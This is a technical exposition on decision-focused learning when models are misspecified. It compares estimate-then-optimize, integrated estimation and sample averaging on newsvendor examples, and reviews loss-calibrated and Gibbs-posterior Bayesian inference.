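*Contextual Optimization Under Model Misspecification* (Bennouna, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding the best decisions a wrong model allows. Its preprint, *Addressing misspecification in contextual optimization*, measures misspecification by the regret of the best policy in the model class and calls this the misspecification gap. The usual measure, the distance between predicted and true costs, is less suitable for decisions. A model that doubles every route's travel time predicts badly but still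 picks the fastest route, so the misspecification gap would be zero. For the two newspapers, the corresponding gap is 8.7, and no training method can reduce it without changing the class.

### The best parameters can be hard to find

The inequality between limiting regrets assumes that IEO finds the $\theta$ with the lowest average cost on the data. This average is often not convex in $\theta$, so a training algorithm can stop at a poor solution. Convex substitutes such as SPO+ avoid this problem, but the guarantee that SPO+ leads to the best decisions assumes that the model class contains the true expected costs.

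The preprint gives an example meant to show that SPO+ can fail without such a class. It has three options, whose true costs are 1, 2 and 2. One model predicts costs of 10, 1.1 and 1, which leads to choosing the third option. The other predicts 1, 3 and 100, which leads to the first option, the correct choice. The first model has the lower squared error because the second is so far off on the third option. The preprint claims that SPO+ also favors the first model, but by the preprint's own formula the SPO+ loss is 20 for the first model and 1 for the second, so minimizing it selects the model that leads to the correct choice.

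SPO+ does fail in the earlier threshold problem where the expected cost is $x$ below zero and $3x$ above it, but the model allows only lines $x-\theta$. If the observed costs contain no noise, the average SPO+ loss for $\theta$ between $-\frac12$ and 0 is, apart from a constant, proportional to

$$(1+2\theta)^2+4\theta^2,$$

which is smallest at $\theta=-0.25$ and not at the best threshold, 0. The regret is then 0.031, compared with 0.125 for least squares and zero for exact IEO. SPO+ achieves three quarters of the possible improvement, but more data would not bring it any closer to the best threshold.

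Huang and Gupta (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, use a different substitute. Let $V(\hat c)=\min_w\hat c^\top w$ be the lowest predicted cost. If one adds a small multiple $h$ of the actual costs $c$ to the predictions, $V$ changes at a rate equal to the actual cost of the chosen decision:

$$\frac{V(\hat c+hc)-V(\hat c)}{h}\approx c^\top w(\hat c).$$

For example, when the predicted costs are 10, 1.1 and 1, the lowest is 1. Adding 0.01 times the true costs to the predictions raises the lowest to 1.02. Dividing this increase by 0.01 gives $0.02/0.01=2$, the true cost of the third option. The same calculation gives 1 for the other model, so this loss identifies the better model. It also changes continuously with the predictions, unlike the decision cost itself.

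Huang and Gupta describe their losses as the first theoretically justified approach to decision-aware learning with misspecified models. The losses are not convex, which Huang and Gupta consider unavoidable because finding a best-in-class policy is itself hard. According to the preprint, their theory guarantees only a local optimum.

Bennouna and colleagues aim for a global one. They choose a target cost $\beta$ and compute the lowest predicted cost twice, once over all policies and once over policies whose actual average cost is at most $\beta$:

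$$\ell^\beta(\theta)=\min_{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}[c^\top\pi(x)]\le\beta}\mathbb{E}[\hat c_\theta(x)^\top\pi(x)]-\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[\hat c_\theta(x)^\top\pi(x)].$$

If the model's preferred policy already meets the target, the restriction changes nothing and the difference is zero. Otherwise the difference is positive, provided the predictions almost never produce ties. Searching for the lowest achievable $\beta$ then leads to the best-in-class policy. In the example with three options and $\beta=1$, the loss is 9 for the first model and 0 for the second.

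The preprint proves that when predictions are linear in $\theta$, every stationary point of this loss is a global minimum. But $\theta=0$ is also a minimum, and it is useless because all predicted costs are then zero and every decision ties. The algorithm must therefore keep $\theta$ away from zero, and the argument that it succeeds assumes that gradient descent does not diverge to infinity. This assumption matters because the theory covers finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard in the worst case, so the method can't be efficient on every problem.

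In the preprint's experiments, the true costs depended on 31 products of five features, and the researchers removed some of these from the model. The new method outperformed least squares and SPO+ when the misspecification was reasonably high. Its guarantees cover only linear costs, and the result on stationary points does not extend to neural networks.

### Changing the model, or doing without one

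If an analyst knows what is wrong with a model, correcting it may be better than training it for the decision. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, the vendor could estimate the standard deviation instead of assuming it to be 1. The model would then be correct, and ETO's expected regret would be about $3.2/n$ in large samples, compared with $5.1/n$ for IEO with the original model. Estimating this one extra parameter makes ETO the better method, although it was worse with the original model. The shortest-path experiment by Hu and colleagues also supports correcting the model, since SPO+ did better than ETO with a rigid wrong model but not with a flexible one.

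However, analysts often do not know which part of a model is wrong, and each additional parameter makes the estimates noisier. Lan and colleagues describe this as a bias-variance tradeoff for nearly correct models.

SAA avoids the modeling error, so for the two newspapers with the wrong link, it eliminates regret that IEO cannot. But when the decision depends on features, SAA also has to choose from a restricted class of rules, which may not contain the best one.

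One reason to keep a simple model that is probably wrong is that it is easier to interpret. Huang and Gupta point out that simple model classes are also easier to compute with and generalize well from limited data, and that decision-aware training may still achieve nearly zero regret with them.

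## How wrong the model must be for the order to reverse

The large-sample theorem of Elmachtoub and colleagues favors IEO however small the model's error, because it keeps that error fixed while the amount of data grows without limit. Sampling noise then shrinks to zero, so even a tiny error is eventually large in comparison. The theorem therefore doesn't settle which method is better with limited data, even if every model is wrong.

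If a vendor has 100 days of sales data and the model's error is small compared with the noise in that data, most of the regret comes from noise, which affects estimate-then-optimize (ETO) least.

### An error that shrinks as the data grow

To compare the two, Lan and colleagues let the model's error shrink as the sample grows, an approach called local misspecification. They start from a distribution $P_{\theta_0}$ in the model class and tilt it slightly, so that the true density is approximately

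$$q_t(z) \approx p_{\theta_0}(z)\,\bigl(1 + t\,u(z)\bigr), \qquad t = n^{-\alpha}.$$

The function $u$ is the direction of the model's error, and the number $t$ is its size. The function has mean zero under $P_{\theta_0}$ and is positive where the model assigns too little probability and negative where it assigns too much. If the vendor assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true one is $1+t$, then $u(z) = (z-\theta_0)^2 - 1$, which is positive far from the mean and negative close to it.

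The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the error shrinks. It is unrelated to the exponent in the margin condition, which uses the same symbol.

A shop's demand does not become closer to normally distributed as its records grow longer, and Lan and colleagues warn against taking the set-up literally. It keeps the model error and the sampling noise at comparable sizes in a large-sample calculation, where one of them would otherwise disappear. Sampling error in a decision is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the order of the methods depends on whether $\alpha$ is above or below 1/2. The table lists the methods from best to worst.

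| | Mild, α > 1/2 | Balanced, α = 1/2 | Severe, α < 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error relative to noise | Vanishes | Stays comparable | Grows |
| Bias | Negligible for all | SAA, IEO, ETO | SAA, IEO, ETO |
| Variance | ETO, IEO, SAA | ETO, IEO, SAA | Negligible for all |
| Regret | ETO, IEO, SAA | No general order | SAA, IEO, ETO |

In the mild regime, the limiting distributions and their stochastic dominance are the same as for a correct model, so ETO can keep its lead even when the model is wrong. In the severe regime, regret multiplied by $n^{2\alpha}$ converges to a constant for each method, and the constant for SAA is zero. The theorem and its proof put IEO ahead of ETO, contrary to the paper's discussion of the result. Methods can tie in every column.

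The balanced regime has both kinds of error. If $w_n^*$ is the best decision under the true distribution at sample size $n$, then

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat w - w_n^*) \to N + b,$$

where $N$ is normal noise with mean zero and $b$ is a fixed bias. With $V$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the expected cost, the limit of $n$ times the regret has the average

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[N^\top V N] + \tfrac12\, b^\top V b.$$

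The first term is smallest for ETO and largest for SAA, and the second is smallest for SAA and largest for ETO. IEO is in the middle on both, so it can be the best of the three, but it isn't necessarily.

### Where the bias comes from

The bias has an explicit formula that uses each method's influence function. An influence function $\mathrm{IF}(z)$ measures how much an observation at $z$ shifts the decision. For the newsvendor with costs of 1 and 9, ETO's influence function is $z-\theta_0$. With 100 days of data, a day with demand 2 above the mean raises the ETO order by 0.02. SAA's influence function has only two values, 5.13 if demand exceeded the order and −0.57 if it did not.

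The bias of a method is

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\bigl[u(z)\,\bigl(\mathrm{IF}(z) - \mathrm{IF}^{\text{SAA}}(z)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The average of $u(z)\,\mathrm{IF}(z)$ is the rate at which a method's decision moves as the true distribution moves away from the model in direction $u$. For SAA, this is also the rate at which the best decision moves, because SAA with unlimited data finds the best decision for any distribution. The formula therefore subtracts the rate at which the best decision moves from the rate at which the method's decision moves.

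When the true standard deviation rises above 1, the mean stays the same, so the ETO order does not change. The best order rises by 1.28 for each unit of standard deviation, so at a true standard deviation of 1.1 the ETO order is biased low by about 0.13.

IEO's bias is never larger than ETO's, because IEO moves as close to the best decision as the model allows.

Lan and colleagues prove the result by first treating the data as if they came from $P_{\theta_0}$, where the behavior of all three methods is known, and then reweighting the data to the true distribution. In the balanced regime, Le Cam's third lemma implies that reweighting leaves the variance of each decision unchanged and shifts its mean by the average of $u(z)\,\mathrm{IF}(z)$. The argument works because the ratio between the two likelihoods stays random however large $n$ becomes, which is also why no statistical test can tell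 the two distributions apart with certainty.

### Errors that do little harm

Some model errors barely affect the decision. The bias is zero to first order whenever $u$ is uncorrelated with the difference between a method's influence function and SAA's. Whether an error meets this condition generally depends on the costs. For instance, a wrong standard deviation is harmless when the best order is the median demand.

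Lan and colleagues also give a condition that does not involve the costs. The score is the derivative of $\log p_\theta(z)$ with respect to $\theta$ at $\theta_0$. If $u$ is a multiple of the score, or a weighted sum of scores when there are several parameters, all three methods have zero bias to first order. Small changes in $\theta$ change the model's density in exactly these directions, so the true distribution stays in the model class to first order, and maximum likelihood follows it.

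Their example is a normal model with standard deviation 1, where the true density is proportional to

$$\max\{1+tz,\,0\}\;e^{-z^2/2}.$$

This is not a normal distribution for any $t > 0$. But with $\theta_0 = 0$ the score is $z$, which is also the direction of the tilt. For $t = 0.1$, the mean is 0.1 and the 90th percentile is 1.375. ETO with unlimited data orders 1.382, which is 0.006 too high. The regret is about 0.00003 a day, compared with 0.013 when the standard deviation is wrong by 0.1. ETO would do better than IEO on this problem up to about 50,000 observations.

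The protection holds only to first order. The remaining error scales with $t^2$, so it matters again if $t^2$ shrinks more slowly than the sampling noise, which happens when $\alpha$ is below 1/4.

### The simulations

Lan and colleagues tested the three regimes on a newsvendor problem with several products. They used the model from the 2023 tests, in which a single parameter $\theta$ sets all the mean demands. The true distribution was a tilted version of this model at $\theta = 3$. Each unsold unit cost 5 and each unit short cost 1, so the best order was the 17th percentile of demand. They used two directions of error, one built from the squares of the demands and the other from squared deviations from the means.

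| α | Regime | Error size t at 100 observations | Result in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mild | 0.0001 | ETO lowest, then IEO, then SAA |
| 0.5 | Balanced | 0.1 | IEO lowest |
| 0.1 | Severe | 0.63 | SAA lowest, then IEO, then ETO |

The outer two rows are extreme cases. With $\alpha = 2$ the model is correct for all practical purposes, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it would take ten billion observations to bring $t$ down to 0.1. The balanced row is the informative one, but IEO does not always win when $\alpha = 1/2$. ETO would win if $u$ were multiplied by a small enough constant, which would leave $\alpha$ unchanged.

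The tilt multiplies the normal density by $e^{t\,u(z)}$. With two or more products, this factor grows so fast at extreme demands that the result is not a probability distribution. The simulations must therefore have used some truncation or approximation that the description of the set-up omits, so the size of the effects is less reliable than their order.

### A crossover for one newspaper

For a given problem, one can calculate how much data IEO needs to overtake ETO. Suppose demand is normal with standard deviation 1.1, but the vendor assumes it is 1. The best order is 1.41 above mean demand, while a vendor using ETO aims for 1.28 above it.

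To second order, expected regret is half the curvature of the expected cost, here 0.80, times the sum of the squared bias and the variance of the order. ETO's bias is 0.128 and its variance is $1.21/n$. IEO has no bias, because it can reach the best order by overestimating the mean, but its variance is $3.54/n$. This gives

$$\text{ETO: } 0.013 + \frac{0.97}{n}, \qquad \text{IEO: } \frac{2.82}{n}.$$

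ETO and IEO have equal expected regret at roughly 140 observations. With fewer, ETO does better, even though its model is wrong and IEO's regret approaches zero as the amount of data grows. With 50 days of data, expected regret is about 0.03 a day for ETO and 0.06 for IEO. With 1,000 days, it is 0.014 for ETO and 0.003 for IEO.

The approximation slightly understates ETO's expected cost, because the cost curves more sharply at orders below the best one, where ETO's orders tend to be. Correcting for this lowers the crossover to about 125.

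If the true standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the vendor still assumes 1, the same calculation puts the crossover at

$$n \approx 1.17\,\frac{\sigma^2}{(\sigma-1)^2}.$$

| True standard deviation | ETO's limiting regret per day | Observations at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.0001 | 12,000 |
| 1.05 | 0.003 | 520 |
| 1.1 | 0.013 | 140 |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 40 |

Halving a small error roughly quadruples the amount of data the vendor needs before IEO is the better choice. If the standard deviation is off by 1%, the vendor needs almost 33 years of daily sales, compared with six weeks if it is off by 20%.

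An error near the crossover is also hard to detect. With 140 days of data and a true standard deviation of 1.1, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the assumed value of 1 only about 40% of the time, so the vendor can't rely on the test to decide when to switch to IEO.

As in the example with a standard deviation of 2, a vendor who doubts the assumed standard deviation does better by estimating it. ETO's expected regret is then about $1.76/n$, which is lower than IEO's at every sample size and lower than that of ETO with the wrong fixed value once there are about 60 days of data.

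### When each method is best in turn

With one newspaper, IEO and SAA coincide, so there is only one crossover, but with two linked newspapers there are two. Suppose the second newspaper's mean demand is twice the first's, as the model assumes, but both standard deviations are 1.1 and the vendor assumes they are 1. The best orders are both 0.128 higher than the model implies. IEO can't raise both by that amount because the model makes it raise the second order by twice as much as the first, so the best it can do is raise them by 0.077 and 0.154. SAA has no such restriction, but its variance is twice IEO's.

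The table gives the expected regret per day to second order.

| Days of data | ETO | IEO | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.113 |
| 300 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

ETO is best up to about 80 days, IEO from there to about 1,100, and SAA after that. IEO leads for so long because changing $\theta$ can correct 90% of this error, measured by the squared miss. If the vendor had the standard deviations right and the link between the means wrong, changing $\theta$ could correct less of the error. IEO would then share more of ETO's bias and would lead for a shorter time or not at all.

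### What a practitioner can observe

These calculations require the true distribution, which the vendor doesn't have. The vendor can't use Lan and colleagues' bias formula either, because it depends on the unknown direction $u$. But the vendor can calculate what each method's orders would have cost on days not used for fitting.

Comparing the methods on the same days is important. In the example with a standard deviation of 1.1, the daily cost of the best order has a standard deviation of 1.8. Most of that variation comes from demand and affects any sensible order alike. The difference in daily cost between the order ETO converges to and the best order has a standard deviation of only 0.4.

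*Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (Wager, 2019) demonstrated this cancellation for cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others. Over 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,600 observations each, the cross-validated errors of two prediction methods had almost the same distribution, although one method was clearly more accurate. But the difference between the two errors within each data set consistently showed which method was better.

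That success does not carry over to the balanced case. Wager assumes that the typical prediction error shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 1/4 and 1/2. The gap between two methods is then of order $n^{-2\gamma}$, and the noise in comparing them is smaller, of order $n^{-(1/2+\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 1/2$, the rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters, both are of order $1/n$. The gap and the noise then shrink equally fast as $n$ grows, so the probability of choosing the wrong method need not go to zero.

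Even with a fixed error, finding out which method is better takes a lot of data. With unlimited data for fitting, ETO would cost 0.014 a day more than IEO in the example. On 1,000 held-out days, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.012, so the vendor would pick the wrong method about one time in seven. The gap reaches two standard errors only after about 3,300 held-out days, although IEO is already the better method after 140 days. Picking the wrong method costs little in this example, since 0.014 is less than 1% of the vendor's unavoidable cost of 1.93 a day.

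Holding data back also means comparing the methods on less data than the chosen one will use. If a vendor with 200 days of data fits both methods to half of them, the comparison is at 100 days, where ETO is better, even though IEO is better at 200. Ten-fold cross-validation mostly avoids this because it fits each model to 180 days. But the fitted models then share most of their data, which makes it harder to estimate the uncertainty in the result. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) calls this dependence a major challenge for comparing models.

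The vendor could combine the two methods instead of choosing one. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, study a similar problem in estimating a single number, where one estimator is precise but possibly biased and the other is robust but noisy. If the researcher knows a bound on the bias, the best approach is to shrink the robust estimate towards the precise one. When the bound is unknown, their estimators keep the worst-case risk as close as possible, in percentage terms, to what a researcher who knew the bound could achieve.

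In the newsvendor example, ETO and IEO each have an expected regret of about 0.020 a day at the crossover of 140 days. Averaging their two orders lowers the regret to 0.013, because it halves ETO's bias and removes much of IEO's extra noise. But the best weights change with the amount of data, and a vendor who kept averaging equally would always be left with half of ETO's bias.

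## Bayesian inference that takes the decision into account

ETO and IEO each settle on a single value of $\theta$. A Bayesian analyst instead gives every value a probability, starting from a prior $\pi(\theta)$ that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data $D$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(z_i).$$

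Let $C(w,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[c(w,z)]$ be the expected cost of decision $w$ if $\theta$ were true. The Bayesian decision minimizes the average of this cost over the posterior:

$$w^{\text{Bayes}}=\arg\min_w\int C(w,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

As in ETO, the cost function enters only at the second step. Still, if the prior and the model express what the analyst believes, no other method, including IEO, can achieve a lower expected cost under those beliefs. The expected cost of any rule for turning data into decisions is the posterior expected cost of the resulting decision, averaged over all the data sets that could occur. Minimizing the posterior expected cost for each data set therefore minimizes the average.

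In the newsvendor example with costs of 1 and 9, ten days of demand data average 10.0, and the standard deviation is known to be 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for mean demand is normal with mean 10 and variance 1/10. Adding the daily variance of 1 gives tomorrow's demand a variance of 1.1. The Bayesian order is the 90th percentile of that demand, 11.34. ETO orders 11.28 because it treats the estimated mean as exact. If the model is correct, the slightly larger Bayesian order lowers expected regret from 0.089 to 0.086 a day, whatever the true mean.

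The argument for estimating first and optimizing second assumes an exact posterior and a correct model. When the posterior has to be approximated, the analyst can adapt the approximation to the decision. A wrong model needs a different remedy, because even its exact posterior can lead to bad decisions.

### A reactor and three approximations

For most large models, nobody can compute the posterior $p$ exactly. Variational inference replaces it with the member $q$ of a convenient family, such as the normal distributions, that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. This criterion doesn't involve the decision. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, argued that it should, and illustrated the problem with the example of a power plant.

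Suppose an operator is unsure of a reactor's temperature and must decide whether to shut the reactor down or keep it running. A shutdown incurs a loss of 1, while running the reactor above 360 degrees causes a meltdown, with a loss of 20. The operator should therefore shut down if the probability that the temperature exceeds 360 degrees is above 5%. The posterior has two peaks, with 92% of the probability around 300 degrees and 8% around 380, each with a standard deviation of 10.

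| Distribution of the temperature | Probability above 360 | Expected cost of running | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 7.8% | 1.56 | Shut down |
| Normal, mean 300, s.d. 10 (variational inference) | about 0 | about 0 | Run |
| Normal, mean 306.4, s.d. 23.9 (same mean and variance as the posterior) | 1.2% | 0.25 | Run |
| Normal, mean 320, s.d. 30 | 9.1% | 1.82 | Shut down |

The last distribution has the wrong mean and spread, but it leads to the right decision. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore judge an approximation by the extra posterior expected loss of the decision it leads to. In this example, the extra loss is 0.56 for the two distributions that lead to keeping the reactor running and zero for the last one. It is also zero for every other normal distribution with more than 5% of its probability above 360.

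### A bound on expected utility

Nobody can minimize this extra cost directly without the exact posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues instead maximize a lower bound. They turn costs into positive utilities, $u(w,\theta)=M-C(w,\theta)$, where $M$ is larger than any possible cost. For any distribution $q$, multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\log\int p(\theta\mid D)\,u(w,\theta)\,d\theta=\log\int q(\theta)\,\frac{p(\theta\mid D)\,u(w,\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

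The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the right-hand side is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log u(w,\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\bigr).$$

The first term is larger when the decision does well under $q$, and the second is the usual objective of variational inference. The gap between the bound and the true value is the divergence of $q$ from a utility-weighted posterior proportional to $p(\theta\mid D)\,u(w,\theta)$.

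The algorithm alternates between two updates. With the decision fixed, it moves $q$ as close as possible to the utility-weighted posterior. With $q$ fixed, it picks the decision with the highest $\mathbb{E}_q[\log u(w,\theta)]$. Neither update can lower the bound, and the algorithm stops when the decision no longer changes.

On the reactor, this algorithm gives the wrong answer. With $M=21$, running has utility 21 below 360 degrees and 1 above, while a shutdown always has utility 20. If the algorithm starts from a shutdown, the weighting is constant, so $q$ settles on the main peak at 300 and the algorithm switches to running. The weighting then shrinks the dangerous peak further. Finding the overall maximum would not help either, because the bound is higher for running (2.96) than for shutting down (2.91), although the true expected utility is lower (19.4 against 20). A single normal distribution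 can't cover both peaks, and this loosens the bound more for the shutdown.

Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, found the same failure when they simulated a reactor with noisy temperature readings. Ordinary variational inference, its loss-calibrated version and expectation propagation all left the reactor running. Expectation propagation builds up an approximation by matching means and variances one observation at a time. Their new method also treats the utility as one extra observation, and it was the only method that shut the reactor down.

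The constant $M$ is also awkward because adding the same amount to every utility changes the calibration, even though it never changes the best decision. As $M$ grows, the relative differences between utilities shrink and the method approaches ordinary variational inference. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, showed that calibration has the strongest effect when the lowest utility is zero. With an unbounded loss such as squared error, no finite $M$ is large enough, so they set $M$ to a high percentile of the losses observed after ordinary inference, or use $e^{-\gamma\,\text{loss}}$ as the utility.

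### How much calibration has helped

The measured gains are mostly small. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated classification problems with 15 training points each. They scored each method on a scale where 0 meant the exact Bayesian decisions and 1 meant the opposite decisions. When the loss from a false positive was 0.19 times the loss from a false negative, calibration lowered the score of a simple normal approximation from 0.0099 to 0.0084. When the ratio was 0.05, calibration lowered it only from 0.1891 to 0.1890, while uncalibrated expectation propagation scored 0.0033.

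Morais and Pillow repeated this kind of test and found no significant difference between the calibrated and uncalibrated versions of either method. But expectation propagation had scores at least 60 times lower than variational inference in every setting. In these problems, a better general-purpose approximation helped far more than adapting a poor one to the decision.

In *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018) applied the bound to networks that have a distribution over their weights. Their method adds one term to the usual training objective, the logarithm of the expected utility of the current best label for each example. They trained a network to label every pixel in images from a car's camera, with higher utilities for pedestrians, cyclists and cars.

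| Training | Labels | Average utility on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Most probable | 0.619 |
| Standard | Highest expected utility | 0.676 |
| Loss-calibrated | Highest expected utility | 0.685 |

Most of the improvement came from using the utilities to choose the labels, which requires no change to inference. But the classes that mattered most improved by more than the average. The overlap between predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area, rose from 0.28 to 0.39 for cars and from 0.06 to 0.13 for pedestrians.

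Cobb and colleagues also tested the common practice of giving more weight in the training loss to classes where errors do more harm. On handwritten digits with half of the training labels corrupted, this did worse than standard training, while loss calibration did best. They explain that reweighting, unlike using a utility, changes the assumed noise in the data, so the network fits the wrong labels more closely.

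For continuous decisions, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues reduced the average loss by about 1% in a small model of eight schools and by 1% to 4% in predicting how often people listened to different artists. In the second task, ordinary variational inference was about ten times faster than their method.

### Correcting the decision afterwards

Loss-calibrated inference must be rerun whenever the loss function changes. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) instead leaves the approximate posterior unchanged and trains a small neural network to turn percentiles of the predictive distribution into a decision. On the same listening data, the network reduced the loss by 7% to 24% when over- and underestimates were penalized at fixed rates per unit, but gave no improvement for squared error. In another experiment, variational inference failed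 badly in 3 of 10 runs, and the network recovered nearly optimal decisions in all three.

Because the network learns from observed outcomes, it can also override the model. When the researchers fitted a straight line to strongly curved data, an unrestricted network learned to follow the data instead of the line. They considered this a fault because users could no longer rely on the model to interpret the decisions, so they added a penalty that keeps decisions close to those the model implies. For someone who cares only about how well the decisions perform, overriding a wrong model is an advantage, and it is how IEO improves on ETO. Some of the 7% to 24% may have come from overriding the model, because the researchers fixed the noise level of the listening model instead of estimating it.

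In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) object to loss-calibrated inference on principle as well, because a posterior should change only when the data or prior beliefs change, not when the utility function does. They instead correct the predictive distribution with a second network, using the same kind of lower bound and only unlabeled examples. In one test, a classifier could refer difficult images to an expert for a fee, and the correction lowered the average cost at every fee they tried. It also improved the labeling of pedestrians, cyclists and cars in street scenes.

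The reason this works is less clear. Without labels, the correction network gets no new evidence about where the original predictions are wrong. If it could represent any correction, the bound would be highest at or near the decision that is already best under the uncorrected predictions. The gains may therefore come from how the correction network smooths predictions across similar inputs.

### A wrong model with an exact posterior

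The goal of loss calibration is to maximize expected utility under the model's own posterior. At best, it recovers the decision that an analyst with the exact posterior would make, which can still be bad if the model is wrong.

The earlier vendor assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true one is 2. The posterior is exactly normal and easy to compute, so there is no approximation error to correct. Yet as the data accumulate, the Bayesian order approaches 11.28, the same poor order as ETO, and would do so even with perfect loss calibration.

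Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) analyzed how posteriors behave under misspecification. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates around the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also where ETO converges. In large samples it is approximately normal, but usually with the wrong spread. For one parameter, let $H$ be the curvature of the expected loss per observation, here the negative log-likelihood, and let $J$ be the variance of its slope. Then

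$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{1}{nH},\qquad \text{actual variance of the estimate}\approx\frac{J}{nH^2}.$$

When the model is correct, $J=H$ and the two agree. For this vendor, $H=1$ and $J=4$, so the posterior's standard deviation is half what it should be. A 95% credible interval, the range to which the posterior assigns 95% probability, contains the true mean in only 67% of samples. More data narrows the interval but does not change this percentage.

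### Gibbs posteriors

To aim for a different parameter, the analyst has to change how the data enter the posterior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replaced the likelihood with a loss function $\ell(\theta,z)$ of the analyst's choosing. Their framework, which appeared in a journal in 2016, selects the distribution $\nu$ that minimizes

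$$\omega\int\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,z_i)\,\nu(d\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first term favors parameters with a low loss on the data, the second keeps $\nu$ close to the prior, and the learning rate $\omega$ sets the balance. The whole expression equals a constant plus the divergence of $\nu$ from

$$\pi_\omega(\theta\mid D)\propto\pi(\theta)\exp\Bigl\{-\omega\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,z_i)\Bigr\},$$

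so this distribution, called a Gibbs posterior, is the minimizer. With $\omega=1$ and the negative log-likelihood as the loss, it is the ordinary posterior.

The Bayesian counterpart of IEO uses the loss $\ell(\theta,z)=c(w_\theta,z)$, which is what the decision implied by $\theta$ would have cost on a past day. With a flat prior, the most probable $\theta$ is the IEO estimate. As the data accumulate, the distribution concentrates on the parameter whose decision is best in class. For the vendor who assumes the wrong standard deviation, that parameter is 11.28, which gives the optimal order of 12.56.

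The formula resembles the loss-calibration bound, since both combine a cost term with a divergence. But loss calibration uses costs that the model predicts, which can't reveal that the model is wrong. The Gibbs posterior can reveal this because it uses the costs that decisions would have had on observed days.

Gibbs posteriors, like ordinary ones, also have the useful property that updating on Monday's data and then on Tuesday's gives the same result as updating on both together. Bissiri and Walker (2009), in *On Bayesian learning from Bernoulli observations*, cite their own proof that, within a broad family of divergences, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence guarantees this property.

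A vendor can choose an order by averaging $\theta+1.28$ over the Gibbs posterior. Because the newsvendor's cost is convex in the order, this order costs no more than the average cost of ordering $\theta+1.28$ with $\theta$ drawn at random from the posterior.

### Choosing the learning rate

Unlike a likelihood, a cost has no natural scale. If the vendor switches from pounds to pence, every cost becomes 100 times as large, and $\omega$ must be divided by 100 to leave the posterior unchanged. A high $\omega$ makes the data outweigh the prior quickly and narrows the posterior.

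For the vendor facing a true standard deviation of 2, the curvature of the expected cost at the best order is $H=0.88$, and the slope of the daily cost has variance $J=9$. The Gibbs posterior for the order has a large-sample variance of $1/(n\omega H)$, which is $1.14/n$ when $\omega=1$, but the actual variance of the IEO order is $11.7/n$. A 95% credible interval would therefore contain the best order in only 46% of samples. Setting $\omega=H/J$, about 0.1, corrects the interval's width.

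The vendor doesn't know $H$, which depends on how likely demand is to fall near the best order. Syring and Martin proposed recomputing the posterior on many bootstrap data sets and adjusting $\omega$ until the intervals have the right coverage, which takes a lot of computation. With several parameters, a single value of $\omega$ usually can't correct every variance and correlation, so some intervals end up too wide or too narrow.

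Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, change the loss instead of tuning $\omega$. At its minimum, the original loss has an average slope of zero. Let $\bar m(\theta)$ be the average slope on the data at $\theta$, and let $W(\theta)$ be the variance of the individual slopes. For one parameter, their new total loss is

$$\tfrac12\log W(\theta)+\frac{n\,\bar m(\theta)^2}{2W(\theta)},$$

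and they set $\omega=1$. Near the estimate $\hat\theta$, the average slope is about $H(\theta-\hat\theta)$ and $W$ is about $J$. The posterior is then approximately normal with variance $J/(nH^2)$, exactly the sampling variance that the original version misses.

In the newsvendor problem, let $\hat F$ be the share of past days on which a given order would have covered demand. The second term of the new loss is then

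$$\frac{n(\hat F-0.9)^2}{2\hat F(1-\hat F)},$$

which measures how far that share is from the intended 90%. The currency has dropped out, so there is no scale left to choose.

Frazier and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated regressions with 100 observations each. The variance of the errors changed with the features, but the model assumed it was constant. The ordinary 95% intervals for the two slopes contained the true values 87% of the time, compared with 96% to 97% for the new intervals. But replacing the likelihood can make the posterior much less precise when the model is correct. For a correctly specified model of counts, they used a loss that avoids a difficult calculation in the likelihood. One parameter's average posterior variance was more than six times that of an accurate approximation to the ordinary posterior. With their method, updating in batches may also give a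 different posterior from updating on all the data at once.

These repairs correct the stated uncertainty but mostly do not change the decision. With a flat prior and plenty of data, the vendor orders nearly the same amount at any reasonable learning rate $\omega$. The learning rate affects the order mainly when the prior is informative and data are scarce.

### Whether the result is still a belief

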